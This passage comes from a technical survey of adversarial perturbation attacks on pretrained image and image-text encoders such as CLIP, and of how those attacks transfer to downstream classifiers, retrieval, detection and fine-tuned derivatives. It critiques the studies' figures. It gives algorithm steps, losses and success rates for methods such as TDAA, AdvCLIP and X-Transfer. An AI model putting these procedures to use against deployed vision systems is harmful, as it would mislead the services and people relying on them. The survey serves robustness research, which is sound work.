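3. Clip the perturbation to the budget and add it to x to get x′.
4. Compute the loss and update the generator's weights, leaving the encoder unchanged.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 over the surrogate data.

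The loss combines the distance to the target's embedding with a penalty for changing the image:

L = α‖g(x′) − g(x_t)‖₂ + ‖x′ − x‖₂, with α = 2

Once the generator is trained, the attacker can perturb a new image with one pass through it and no longer needs the encoder. Each new target image requires a new generator.

The closest earlier design is *AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024), which targets models that combine images and text. Its network turns the target image's embedding into a perturbation that can be added to any photo, so the attacker can switch targets without retraining. TDAA, by contrast, adapts the perturbation to the photo under attack. *VisInject* (2026) reuses AnyAttack's published weights and notes the same limit on control: AnyAttack can imitate any image but cannot encode a particular phrase for the victim model to output.

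### Success rates across three datasets

Lei and colleagues attacked ten encoders, each a ResNet-18 pre-trained on CIFAR-10 with a different method, including SimCLR, BYOL and SwAV. They drew the surrogate data and the victim's task from CIFAR-10, STL10 and Animals10 (photos of ten kinds of animal). The encoders stayed frozen except in a separate fine-tuning test.

The table gives the average targeted fooling rate over the ten encoders, in percent, with the lowest rate for any one encoder in brackets.

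| Surrogate data | CIFAR-10 task | STL10 task | Animals10 task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0 (99.98) | 93.4 (73.4) | 60.8 (21.2) |
| STL10 | 99.3 (93.2) | 94.8 (55.8) | 88.6 (51.0) |
| Animals10 | 99.4 (96.0) | 95.4 (77.4) | 97.7 (86.5) |

These rates include images that belonged to the target's class before the attack. Such images make up about 10% of CIFAR-10 and STL10 and 6.5% of Animals10, so the classifiers still had that accuracy when they gave every attacked image the target's label. An attack with no effect would therefore score about the same on an accurate classifier.

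The lowest targeted rate, 21.2%, came from MoCo v3 with CIFAR-10 as surrogate data and Animals10 as the task. The classifier still labelled 55.4% of the attacked images correctly, so the attack mostly failed. MoCo v2+ had a similar rate in the same test, 26.7%, but its classifier labelled only 14.4% of the images correctly, so well over half received a wrong label that the attacker had not aimed for.

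### L2, cosine and contrastive losses

The choice of distance had a large effect. With L2 distance and CIFAR-10 as surrogate data, the rates for six encoders ranged from 73.4% to 100% on CIFAR-10 and STL10. Cosine distance was erratic. On both tasks, it reached 100% for SimCLR and 0% for MoCo v2+, while for NNCLR it reached 100% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on STL10. It did better than L2 distance in one case, MoCo v3 on STL10, with 100% compared to 73.4%.

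Lei and colleagues attribute the failures to cosine distance ignoring an embedding's length, which can change the answer of a head with constant terms. Suppose the head scores class 1 as e₁ + 1 and class 2 as e₂. A target embedding at (2, 4) scores 3 and 4, so the head assigns it to class 2. An attacked image's embedding at (0.5, 1) points in the same direction, so its cosine distance to the target is zero, but it scores 1.5 and 1, so the head assigns it to class 1. The explanation also accounts for the success of cosine distance in the illusions attack, where the head compares only the directions of embeddings.

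The contrastive InfoNCE loss gave rates of 9.5% to 12.0%, no better than an attack that has no effect. The loss pulls each attacked image towards its target and pushes it away from other examples, but in TDAA every image has the same target, so there are no suitable examples to push it away from. AnyAttack trains successfully with a similar loss because each batch contains many different targets. The problem seems to be combining the loss with a single target.

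### Shared patterns and other target images

To test whether each image needs its own perturbation, Lei and colleagues replaced the generator with one pattern for all images. Using Animals10 as surrogate data, they got these average rates over seven encoders, in percent:

| Perturbation | CIFAR-10 task | STL10 task | Animals10 task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared pattern | 34.9 | 76.1 | 9.1 |
| One per image (TDAA) | 99.98 | 99.9 | 99.97 |

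Tailoring the perturbation to each image clearly helped, but Lei and colleagues' own results contradict their conclusion that a targeted attack needs it. The shared pattern's success rate exceeded 90% on STL10 for four of the seven encoders. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports universal targeted attacks, computed with CLIP, that succeeded on up to 85% of ImageNet images and over 99% of CIFAR-10 images. The weak averages for the shared pattern may partly reflect how Lei and colleagues optimised it.

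The main experiments all used one target image. Lei and colleagues then tried nine others from Animals10 against the SupCon encoder. Averaged over the three tasks, the attack's success rate ranged from 83.7% for a butterfly to 100% for a sheep. The lowest single result was 73.5%, for a spider on STL10. They infer that almost any image can serve as a target. This is reasonable for SupCon, but they did not test it on the encoders that resisted the attack best.

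### Other encoders and image retrieval

Lei and colleagues also trained the generator on one encoder and attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers built on others. They report average rates of 61% to 83%, depending on the source encoder, but each average includes the source encoder itself, at 100%. Without it, the averages are 56% for SwAV, 76% for SupCon, 79% for MoCo v2+ and 81% for SimCLR. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 3.6% (SwAV to VIbCReg) to 99.9% (SimCLR to SwAV). As with AdvEncoder, the encoders' shared architecture and training images probably made transfer easier.

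Lei and colleagues also used attacked images as retrieval queries and measured how often the top ten results matched the target's class. The average rates ranged from 79.6% to 99.9% across the pairs of datasets. For MoCo v2+, with CIFAR-10 as surrogate data and Animals10 as the task, the rate was 99.9%, but the classifier gave only 26.7% of attacked images the target's label. An embedding can lie near images of the target's class and still fall on the wrong side of the classification head's decision boundary. The retrieval measure may also be more lenient than the classification measure, because Lei and colleagues do not say whether all ten results must match or only one.

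The attack also worked on encoders other than ResNets. On a vision transformer pre-trained on CIFAR-10 with DINO, its average success rate was 81% to 92%, depending on the surrogate data, and the lowest result was 52.5%. On CLIP, the averages were 89% to 99.7% and the lowest result was 67.7%. CLIP is the most realistic victim in the study because developers build on it and its training data were far broader than CIFAR-10.

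### The missing budget and the narrow range of tasks

Lei and colleagues say they limit the perturbation to ε but give neither its value nor the norm, so TDAA's rates can't be compared fairly with those of attacks at 8/255 or 10/255. The limit may be loose. Raising α from 2 to 5 made the perturbations noticeable, and removing the image-quality penalty made the attacked images look visibly different from the originals. Clipping at a small ε would have prevented both effects, though they may have removed the clipping in these tests.

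The tasks are also small and similar. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, and CIFAR-10 and STL10 share nine of their ten classes. Animals10 differs more from both, and the average rate was lowest when the attacker had only CIFAR-10 images and the task was Animals10. With ten classes, the region that receives each label can be large, so a rough match to the target image may be enough.

Targeted attacks can succeed even when there are many classes. The iris classifier had 1,000 classes, and the illusions attack succeeded with ImageNet labels at 1/255. But both attacks optimised each image separately, over thousands of steps. Lei and colleagues did not test whether a generator that computes its perturbation in one pass can match a target closely enough for tasks with this many classes.

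## Attacks made on image-text encoders such as CLIP

CLIP also has a public text encoder, which places captions in the same embedding space as images. An attacker can therefore push an image's embedding away from its caption's embedding as well as from the clean image's embedding. Many users also classify images by comparing them with captions instead of training a classification head. An attacker who can guess those captions can reproduce the victim's classifier.

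### A head made of captions

Zero-shot classification scores each class c by v·t_c, where v is the image's embedding and t_c is the embedding of the class's caption, both scaled to length 1. This is a linear head with no constant terms and with the caption embeddings as weights. Anyone who knows the class names can compute these weights with the public text encoder. The attack in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) uses them to raise the classification loss for the true label. It is not downstream-agnostic, because the attacker knows the task.

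Zero-shot margins can be small because even genuine photos may match their own captions only loosely, as they did on ImageBind. If an image has a similarity of 0.29 to the right caption and 0.25 to the runner-up, and the captions have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, the two weight vectors differ by √(2 − 1.6) ≈ 0.63. The decision boundary is then 0.04/0.63 ≈ 0.06 from the image's embedding, while fully reversing the embedding would move it by 2.

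*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports that perturbations optimised against one fixed caption template often fail against richer descriptions of the same image. An attacker who guesses the class names but not the wording of the captions may therefore do worse than expected.

Silva and colleagues attacked CLIP without captions, using only its image encoder. On 1,000 ImageNet photos with a perturbation budget of 8/255, maximising the distance between clean and attacked embeddings cut zero-shot accuracy to 0.1%. Adding their attention objective cut it to 0%. Three attacks that used captions also cut accuracy to 0%, so this test cannot show whether captions help.

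Their retrieval test, which used a budget of 2/255, is more informative. The task was to find the right caption for each photo in COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The image-only attack kept the right caption out of first place for 99.81% of photos. SGA, an older attack that uses the captions and alters both captions and photos, reached 99.85%. When it altered only the photos, it reached 97.30%. Captions therefore add very little when the attacker has the victim's own encoder.

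Captions may help an attack more when the target encoder differs from the one used to compute the perturbations. Silva and colleagues computed perturbations on a CLIP vision transformer and tested them on a CLIP ResNet. SGA, which also alters the captions, disrupted 11.2% of caption searches, compared with 6.4% for the image-only attack. Both rates are low, and part of SGA's lead may come from the altered captions.

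### The first attacks on models derived from CLIP

In 2022, Ban and Dong tested PAP on CLIP's ResNet-50 as well as on self-supervised encoders. The version with noise images had an average success rate of 93.61% over the same ten fine-tuned tasks, well above its rates on the ResNet-50s from SimCLRv2 and MoCo. The version that attacks only the first layer averaged 81.00%, below the 89.06% of FFF, an older attack that enlarges activations in every layer. Attacking the second layer as well raised PAP's average to 91.41%.

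These rates probably overstate the attack's effect. They are error rates, which include mistakes the CLIP classifiers would make without an attack, and Ban and Dong don't report the classifiers' accuracy on clean images. Even the weakest of the 11 attacks they compared exceeded 98% on the bird task, so that classifier may have been poor before the attacks.

In the results by task, eight of the 11 attacks have exactly the same rate, 80.41%, in the column labelled CIFAR-100. A classifier that answers "1" to every picture in the house-number test set is also wrong on 80.41% of them. The columns are probably mislabelled, and the house-number classifier probably gave every attacked image the same answer. Mislabelled columns would not change the averages.

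Lv, Chen and colleagues (2023) designed a per-image attack for CLIP in *Downstream Task-agnostic Transferable Attacks on Language-Image Pre-training Models*. Their method randomly crops and resizes both the whole image and local patches, so that the perturbation does not depend on the exact framing. It then lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked features at intermediate layers, and DTA took a similar approach a year later. They report that their method outperforms strong earlier attacks on three CLIP image encoders and three downstream tasks.

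### AdvCLIP's graph of neighbours

*AdvCLIP* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) has the same lead author as AdvEncoder and much of the same design, but it addresses a problem specific to image-text encoders. An attack may move the embedding of a dog photo far enough that an image classifier labels it a cat, while the embedding is still closer to captions about dogs than to any others. *AdvCLIP* therefore tries to disrupt the embedding's relations to other images and captions, as well as change its position.

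They describe those relations with a graph. For each image j in a batch, let d_ij be its cosine distance to image i, and let ρ_j be its distance to its nearest neighbour. The connection from j to i has the weight

p(i|j) = [2 − (d_ij − ρ_j)] / Σ_{k≠j} [2 − (d_jk − ρ_j)]

The weights for each image j sum to 1, so p(i|j) acts as the probability that i is a neighbour of j. Subtracting ρ_j keeps every image connected to the graph, because the nearest neighbour gets the full value of 2 in the numerator no matter how isolated image j is.

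Suppose image j has three possible neighbours at distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. The numerators of their weights are 2, 1.6 and 1.2, which gives weights of 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25. If an attack reverses the order of the distances, the weights become 0.25, 0.33 and 0.42. The attacker tries to maximise the cross-entropy between the clean and attacked weights, which measures how badly one set predicts the other. In this example it rises from 1.08 to 1.16.

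As in AdvEncoder, a generator produces one universal patch covering 3% of the image. The generator minimises

L = 10·L_adv + 5·L_tpd + L_q + L_gan

- L_adv contains two contrastive terms. One pushes the attacked image away from its clean embedding and the other pushes it away from its caption.
- L_tpd is minus the cross-entropy between the graph of the attacked images and the graphs of the clean images and of the captions.
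- L_q penalises the size of the change.
- L_gan comes from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell patched images from clean ones. The generator is rewarded when the discriminator mistakes a patched image for a clean one.

The attacker needs surrogate images with matching text, which AdvEncoder does not require. Zhou and colleagues used four image-text datasets in batches of 16, so each graph had 16 images.

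In a retrieval test on CLIP's ResNet-50, L_adv alone gave a weak attack, and adding the graph term made it much stronger. Zhou and colleagues did not remove the caption terms separately from the image terms, so it is unknown how much the text encoder contributed.

### Results with trained heads

AdvCLIP's threat model assumes that the user trains only a linear layer. Zhou and colleagues argue that fine-tuning CLIP itself would defeat the purpose of choosing it. They tested five CLIP image encoders, of which two are ResNets and three are vision transformers. The table gives results for patches computed on NUS-WIDE, a collection of web images with text. The error rate is the percentage of patched images that the classifier misclassifies.

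| Task | Average error rate | Average accuracy lost (points) | Lowest and highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6 | 63.3 | 44.0–98.0 |
| STL10 | 63.7 | 57.9 | 17.8–98.0 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 91.0 | 70.1 | 86.8–95.9 |
| ImageNet | 88.0 | 72.1 | 60.4–99.7 |

The vision transformer ViT-B/16 has the highest error rate in every row. But when Zhou and colleagues computed the patches on another collection, XmediaNet, ViT-B/16 had the lowest error rate of the five encoders on both CIFAR-10 (55.0%) and STL10 (21.8%). They conclude from their retrieval tests that vision transformers are more vulnerable than ResNets, but the classification results suggest that the ranking depends heavily on the surrogate data.

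Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* that ordinary edits such as JPEG compression and brightness changes shift the embeddings of six encoders from OpenAI and Meta and can lower the accuracy of downstream classifiers even without an attacker.

### AdvCLIP on retrieval

For retrieval, Zhou and colleagues measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when relevant items rank nearer the top. On ViT-B/16, with patches computed on NUS-WIDE, the score fell by 55 to 80 points across four datasets when the query was a patched image. It fell by 58 to 66 points when the query was a caption and the patched images were in the collection. For CLIP's ResNet-101, the score fell by 23 to 59 points with image queries and 4 to 37 with caption queries.

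AdvCLIP did far better than older attacks in the same tests. With ResNet-50 on the Pascal dataset, it lowered the two retrieval scores by 67.0 and 58.5 points. An older patch attack lowered them by 30.0 and 20.5 points, and none of the five universal perturbations lowered either score by more than 8. PAP lowered them by only 1.0 and 0.5.

PAP failed here but reached 93.61% on classifiers fine-tuned from the same type of CLIP encoder. The two tests differ in their tasks and in how the victims were trained, and Zhou and colleagues do not report the budget they allowed the older perturbations. Their comparison is therefore clearer evidence that AdvCLIP's patch outperforms an earlier patch than that it outperforms perturbations in general. They also tested Co-Attack, which computes a separate perturbation for each image, by choosing one of its perturbations at random and adding it to every image.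 Co-Attack was not designed for this use.

### How X-Transfer chooses encoders

AdvCLIP assumes that the attacker has the victim's encoder. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, drop this assumption and compute one universal perturbation that should work on CLIP encoders the attacker has never used. The usual approach is to attack several encoders at once, but the cost grows with each encoder. X-Transfer keeps a large pool and uses only a few of its members at each step:

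1. Draw a batch of surrogate images and add the current pattern δ.
2. Give every encoder in the pool a selection score, and choose the k encoders with the highest scores.
3. For each chosen encoder, compute the average cosine similarity between clean and attacked embeddings.
4. Update that encoder's reward, a moving average of these similarities.
5. Change δ by a small step that lowers the average similarity over the k encoders, and clip it to the budget.
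6. Repeat.

A high similarity means that the pattern does not yet fool the encoder, so the attack returns to the encoders that resist it. The selection score for encoder i is

Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where Rᵢ is its reward, nᵢ is the number of times the attack has chosen it, and n is the total number of choices so far. The second term favours encoders that the attack has rarely tried. Suppose that after 100 choices the attack has used encoder A 40 times, with a reward of 0.3, and encoder B 10 times, with a reward of 0.2. Their scores are 0.78 and 1.16, so the attack chooses B, although A currently resists more.

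Huang and colleagues used pools of 16, 32 and 64 encoders and chose a quarter of the pool at each step. With the pool of 16, choosing one encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16 and took 0.3 GPU-days instead of 8.

### X-Transfer's zero-shot results

Huang and colleagues tested X-Transfer only on zero-shot classification, not on trained heads. They define success as the share of clean accuracy that the attack removes, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. The table gives averages over nine victim encoders outside the pools, at a budget of 12/255. C-PGC, an earlier universal attack on CLIP, had the best average of the older methods. Huang and colleagues score caption retrieval on how often the right caption comes first.

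| Task | C-PGC | X-Transfer, 1 encoder | Pool of 16 | Pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63.7 | 72.7 | 86.6 | 87.6 |
| STL10 | 28.2 | 19.2 | 46.8 | 57.1 |
| Traffic signs | 70.2 | 72.3 | 89.3 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet | 40.4 | 31.2 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Average of eight classification tasks | 51.6 | 48.4 | 69.2 | 75.6 |
| Caption retrieval, COCO | 43.8 | 42.3 | 63.7 | 71.8 |

AdvCLIP's pattern averaged at most 3.1% in the same classification tests. It can do great damage to models built on the encoder used to compute it but has little effect on most other CLIP encoders.

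The size of the pool matters more than the scoring rule used to select encoders. With 16 encoders, choosing them at random averaged 66.9%, compared with 69.2% for the scoring rule and 48.4% for an attack on a single encoder. Random choice therefore provides about nine tenths of the improvement. Huang and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that the reward is the main driver of X-Transfer's success.

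The objective also matters. ETU, another universal attack, uses a loss designed for image-text encoders. It averaged 49.8% on its own and 48.2% when Huang and colleagues combined it with their pool of 16 encoders. The simple cosine objective, which needs no captions, gained more than 20 points from the same pool. Changing the surrogate images from ImageNet to COCO had a smaller effect, lowering the average from 69.2% to 65.4%.

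None of the nine victims is in a pool, but the largest pool contains encoders trained with the same method and data as four of them. One of these four was trained with SigLIP, a variant of CLIP that judges each image-caption pair separately. The other five victims are OpenAI encoders, which have no such match because OpenAI has not released their training images. X-Transfer beat the older attacks on all nine victims, so its advantage does not depend on having a match in the pool.

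Huang and colleagues also tried patches. The average success rate rose from 49.9% with the pool of 16 to 96.0% with the pool of 64. They attribute this to the larger pool, but they also reduced the penalty on patch size to a third of its earlier value, which allows larger patches. It is therefore unclear how much of the increase came from the larger pool.

### Aiming a universal pattern at a caption

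An attacker who wants the classifier to give a particular answer needs the text encoder. In the targeted version of X-Transfer, the attacker writes a caption and computes a pattern that raises every image's similarity to it. Huang and colleagues added the caption to each classifier as an extra class and counted an attack as successful if the classifier assigned the image to that class. With 64 encoders, the success rate averaged 80.4% over ten target captions. It was 100% on CIFAR-10 and 92.7% on STL10 but 57.2% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 ordinary classes besides the caption.

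On STL10, the targeted pattern removed more of the accuracy than the untargeted one, which removed only 57.1%. Moving an image towards a caption gives it a definite new class, whereas many images stay in their old class when they are only moved away from their clean embedding. However, the comparison is uneven because an ordinary STL10 classifier does not have the extra class.

Even the untargeted patterns seem to add a new concept. Many look to people like buildings mixed with scraps of text, but CLIP encoders match them with unrelated concepts such as cheese.

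Perturbations computed jointly on several public CLIP models can also fool commercial search tools. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), a screenshot of an image perturbed this way misled reverse image search.

### Transfer to detection and segmentation

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) observes that retrieval is a common test for these attacks because it depends directly on the shared embedding space. Tasks that locate objects depend on finer detail. In *Bridging the Task Gap*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks transfer between CLIP and two models derived from it: DenseCLIP, an object detector fine-tuned from CLIP, and ZegCLIP, which labels every pixel.

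The table gives their results for CLIP and DenseCLIP, both with a ResNet-50, at a budget of 8/255. The detection score is mean average precision, and the retrieval score is the percentage of images for which the right caption ranks first. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Attack computed on | Detection score, DenseCLIP | Retrieval score, CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 24.0 | 46.2 |
| CLIP alone | 20.3 | 0.1 |
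| DenseCLIP alone | 0.0 | 42.1 |
| Both at once | 0.0 | 39.1 |
| DenseCLIP, then CLIP | 5.1 | 0.2 |

The second row shows the downstream-agnostic case. The attack on CLIP destroyed retrieval but removed only about 15% of the detector's score. Transfer from the detector to retrieval was weaker, with a loss of about 9%. This contradicts the claim in *Bridging the Task Gap* that attacks computed on fine-grained tasks, such as detection, often transfer better than those computed on coarse ones, such as retrieval.

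Attacking both models at once barely harmed CLIP. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a gradient conflict, in which the changes that harm the detector often differ from those that harm CLIP, and the detector's gradients dominate. Suppose raising one pixel increases the detector's loss at a rate of 0.9 and lowers CLIP's loss at a rate of 0.2. The sum is +0.7, so an attack that follows its sign raises the pixel, which harms the detector but helps CLIP. If this happens at most pixels, the joint attack becomes an attack on the detector alone.

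*Bridging the Task Gap* proposes MT-AdvCLIP, which attacks the models in turn. It first perturbs the image by up to 6/255 to attack the detector, then by up to 2/255 to attack CLIP, whose retrieval a small perturbation can disrupt. With the same total perturbation budget, the version for ZegCLIP cut the segmentation score by 74.9% and CLIP's retrieval score by 91.7%. The size of the gain on detection is uncertain because the paper reports a loss of 78.8% in one comparison and 89.8% in another for what appears to be the same attack.

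MT-AdvCLIP needs the derivative model's weights and the correct labels, so an attacker who has only CLIP cannot use it. The relevant result for that attacker is the modest damage to DenseCLIP.

That result does not mean that detection and segmentation are safe in general. Pulfer and colleagues' label-free attack severely degraded segmentation with DINOv2, but the encoder was frozen and the attack targeted the patch tokens that the segmentation head used. DenseCLIP has retrained weights, and the attack on CLIP targeted its overall match between image and text. Either difference could explain the weak transfer, and Liu and colleagues did not test them separately.

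## Success against frozen and fine-tuned derivatives

One possible reason the attack on CLIP did so little harm to DenseCLIP is that DenseCLIP's weights were retrained. Four studies show the effect of retraining more directly because each tested derivatives of the same encoders under more than one kind of tuning.

### How tuning alters the shift in the embedding

Let g be the public encoder and g′ the encoder inside the derivative. In a linear probe the two are identical, so an attacked image moves by exactly the displacement that the attacker computed, Δ = g(x′) − g(x), and only the head is unknown. Retraining changes the encoder's output by some amount r, so that g′(x) = g(x) + r(x). The displacement inside the derivative is then

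g′(x′) − g′(x) = Δ + [r(x′) − r(x)]

The attack can still work after a large change to the encoder if retraining adds nearly the same vector to the clean and attacked embeddings. Suppose the attack displaces the embedding by Δ = (−0.11, 0.11). If retraining adds (0.5, 0) to both embeddings, Δ stays the same. If it adds (0.5, 0) to the clean embedding and (0.58, −0.08) to the attacked one, Δ shrinks to (−0.03, 0.03), about a quarter of its original length.

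LoRA can change an attack's effect on a layer's output in only a few dimensions. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B has only a few columns. If the attack changes the layer's input by d, the output changes by Wd + BAd, and BAd lies in a space with no more dimensions than B has columns. With 768 numbers per token and eight columns, the update leaves the attack's effect unchanged in at least 760 dimensions. Small changes can still build up over many layers, so an attack may not survive the whole network.

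Measurements on real derivatives are consistent with this. When Zheng and colleagues compared tokens at layer 8, derivatives tuned with LoRA or AdaptFormer stayed closer to the public encoder than fully fine-tuned ones did.

### Results by tuning method

The table compares tuning methods within each study. A dash means the study did not test that kind of tuning. All numbers are percentages, averaged over the encoders and tasks tested.

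| Attack and study | Encoders | Budget | Measure | Frozen encoder | Parameter-efficient tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTA, Zheng and colleagues | 3 vision transformers | 10/255 | error rate | – | 95.2 (LoRA), 95.3 (AdaptFormer) | 93.1 |
| NRDM, Zheng and colleagues | 3 vision transformers | 10/255 | error rate | – | 85.8 (LoRA), 92.5 (AdaptFormer) | 82.5 |
| TDAA, Lei and colleagues | 6 ResNet-18s | not stated | targeted fooling rate | 99.9 | – | 97.2 |
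| Per-image attacks, Çağatan and colleagues | 8 ResNet-50s | mixed | accuracy lost | 60 | – | 49 |
| Universal attacks, Çağatan and colleagues | 8 ResNet-50s | mixed | accuracy lost | 49 | – | 43 |
| One-step attack on CIFAR-10, Çağatan and colleagues | 8 ResNet-50s | 0.25/255 | accuracy lost | 65 | – | 28 |
| Proxy attacks, Arakelyan and colleagues | 21 of several designs | not stated | error rate | close to white-box | – | much weaker |
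| Backbone attack, Arakelyan and colleagues | 21 of several designs | not stated | error rate | close to white-box | – | close to white-box |

Full fine-tuning reduced the attack's effect in every row with numbers, by 2 to 37 points. The reduction is largest for the weakest attack, a single step that changes each pixel value by a quarter of a unit on the 0–255 scale. The small reductions for DTA and TDAA don't prove that fine-tuning barely changes the encoder, because an attack that fools almost every derivative leaves little room for a visible difference.

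Earlier results suggest that full fine-tuning has a larger effect. In 2018, Wang and colleagues' targeted attacks usually fooled a frozen network but hardly ever a fully fine-tuned one, though the networks and tasks differed. Pulfer and colleagues also found that their attacks transferred poorly after full fine-tuning but well after LoRA.

### The 352 derivatives of Arakelyan and colleagues

In the broadest comparison, from January 2025, Arakelyan and colleagues used 21 public encoders trained with nine self-supervised methods. These included SimCLR, SwAV and DINO, as well as older methods such as colouring in greyscale photos and solving jigsaw puzzles. The encoders were AlexNets (an early convolutional design), ResNets and two small transformers.

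They trained derivatives of each encoder for four tasks: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, 102 kinds of flower, and breeds of cats and dogs. For each task, they either fully fine-tuned the encoder or trained only the head, and gave the head either one layer or three. This makes 16 derivatives per encoder. (For 21 encoders the total would be 336, so the reported 352 implies a 22nd.)

They then treated each derivative as the victim of a proxy attack:

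1. The attacker downloads the victim's public encoder.
2. The attacker trains a derivative of it, the proxy, guessing the victim's task, tuning mode and head depth.
3. The attacker runs an ordinary attack with labels on the proxy, using PGD or its one-step relative FGSM.
4. The attacker submits the resulting images to the victim.

Each proxy represents an attacker with a certain amount of knowledge. For example, a proxy that differs from the victim only in head depth represents an attacker who knows the task and the tuning mode. The study includes about 20,000 comparisons. With 16 derivatives, each encoder has 240 ordered pairs of proxy and victim, which gives roughly 5,000 pairs across all encoders, so the 20,000 must also include different types of attack.

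The backbone attack is the cosine-distance attack on the public encoder. It needs no proxy, and the attacker knows nothing about the victim's task, tuning or head.

#### The two yardsticks

Arakelyan and colleagues compared both attacks with a white-box attack, which uses the victim's own weights, and a black-box attack, which only queries the victim. The black-box attack, Square, makes random changes to an image and keeps those that help. They allowed it ten queries per image.

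The paper describes its ten-query black-box attack as a strong baseline with a sizeable budget, but its own literature review says that black-box attacks typically need between 1,000 and 100,000 queries. The encoder attack's better performance against this baseline is therefore weak evidence, and the comparison with the white-box attack is more useful.

#### What the attacker needs to know

Proxy attacks weakened most when the attacker guessed the wrong tuning mode, less when the attacker guessed the wrong task, and least when the attacker guessed the wrong head depth. They came close to the white-box attack when the victim had trained only its head, but were substantially weaker when it had fine-tuned the whole encoder. Against fully fine-tuned victims, knowing the other settings made almost no difference.

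The backbone attack, by contrast, remained effective under both tuning modes, on all four tasks and with both head depths. Arakelyan and colleagues report that it outperformed almost all the proxy attacks and came close to the white-box attack. They chart the comparison by tuning mode but give no percentages for it in the text, so "close" is their description and not an exact measure.

An attacker who trains a proxy does worse than one who attacks the public encoder directly. One likely reason is that full fine-tuning moves the proxy and the victim away from the public encoder in different directions. If the two changes are equally large and unrelated, the proxy is about √2 times as far from the victim as the public encoder is, which makes the public encoder the better substitute. The attacks also have different objectives. An attack with labels pushes the image over one of the proxy's class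 boundaries, which the victim may not share, while the backbone attack moves the whole embedding as far as it can.

A further experiment supports the first reason. Arakelyan and colleagues trained two sets of derivatives from one SwAV encoder with identical settings except for the batch size, the number of images processed in each training step. They used one set as proxies for the other, to represent an attacker who knows everything about the victim's training except the final weights. On average, the backbone attack did at least as well as the proxies, though the difference was marginal on flowers and pets.

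#### Rates by task

Arakelyan and colleagues tabulate transfer rates only as averages for each encoder and task, combining both tuning modes. Across all encoders except the five trained by colouring in photos, the rates average 54% on CIFAR-10, 74% on CIFAR-100, 47% on pets and 30% on flowers. These are error rates, so they include mistakes the classifiers would have made without an attack.

An average near 50% could mean that the attacks fooled nearly all the derivatives with frozen encoders and almost none of the fine-tuned ones, or that they had moderate success on both. The results for the colouring encoders are harder to interpret. Their rates were 88% to 90% on CIFAR-10 and 98% to 99% on CIFAR-100, about the error rates expected from random guessing, but only 25% to 27% on flowers.

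#### Effects on the victim's confidence

Arakelyan and colleagues also measured the entropy of the victim's predicted probabilities, which is higher when the victim spreads its prediction over many classes than when it strongly favours one. They tested which settings affected entropy using the F-statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them.

On clean images, the victim's tuning mode had no effect (F = 0.00). On attacked images, it had the largest effect of the six settings tested (F = 1,239), slightly ahead of the victim's task (F = 1,184). The proxy's tuning mode had little effect (F = 0.5), so the outcome of an attack depends much more on how the victim was tuned than on how the proxy was. Changes in entropy could also make attacked images easier to detect.

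On average, the backbone attack changed the victim's predicted probabilities more than the white-box attack did. It did not necessarily cause more errors, because a white-box attack can succeed by moving an image just past a decision boundary, while an attack that maximises distance may move it far past that boundary.

### DTA on three kinds of derivative

The 2024 study of DTA by Zheng and colleagues gives the most detailed comparison between parameter-efficient tuning and full fine-tuning, but it did not include linear probes. It used the same ten tasks as Ban and Dong, and each number in the table is the average error rate across them, in percent.

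| Encoder | DTA, full | DTA, LoRA | DTA, AdaptFormer | NRDM, full | NRDM, LoRA | NRDM, AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg (supervised) | 96.4 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 93.6 | 93.0 | 92.6 |
| MAE | 94.8 | 95.6 | 94.9 | 71.4 | 73.0 | 90.4 |
| DINO | 88.1 | 94.3 | 95.9 | 82.5 | 91.4 | 94.6 |
| All three | 93.1 | 95.2 | 95.3 | 82.5 | 85.8 | 92.5 |

They conclude that LoRA and AdaptFormer leave derivatives more vulnerable than full fine-tuning does, because the encoder's original weights stay fixed. This is clearly true for DINO. For AugReg, however, both attacks succeeded slightly more often after full fine-tuning, and for MAE, DTA's success rates were almost the same under all three methods.

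DINO derivatives that read house numbers account for about two thirds of the difference between DTA's average success rates after LoRA and after full fine-tuning, and about four fifths of the difference between AdaptFormer and full fine-tuning. DTA fooled these derivatives on 90.3% of images after AdaptFormer, 78.0% after LoRA and 37.1% after full fine-tuning. On the food task, which has about 100 classes, DTA's rate was at least 98.8% for every encoder and tuning method, so that task could not show any difference between tuning methods.

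Mistakes on clean images also affect the comparison. The fully fine-tuned derivatives and those tuned with LoRA misclassified an average of 14.2% of clean images, and the AdaptFormer derivatives 16.1%. This 1.9-point difference is about the same size as AdaptFormer's disadvantage under DTA, but far too small to explain the 10-point gap between AdaptFormer and full fine-tuning under NRDM.

Other comparisons in the study show more clearly that fully fine-tuned models are harder to attack. PAP's average success rate was 50.7% after full fine-tuning, 63.2% after LoRA and 66.5% after AdaptFormer. On an adversarially pre-trained encoder, success rates were almost 10 points higher after LoRA than after full fine-tuning, although both kinds of derivative were about equally accurate on clean images. The evidence that LoRA is more vulnerable is therefore stronger than DTA's averages suggest, since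 those are too close to the maximum to show it.

Zheng and colleagues tuned the settings of every attack and reported the best result. An attacker without access to the derivative could not do this, so the success rates are closer to an upper limit than to what such an attacker should expect.

### Detection and segmentation

Object detection and segmentation models add large trained parts to the encoder, so they differ from the public encoder more than a classifier does. Zheng and colleagues attacked one of each, both fine-tuned from the MAE encoder.

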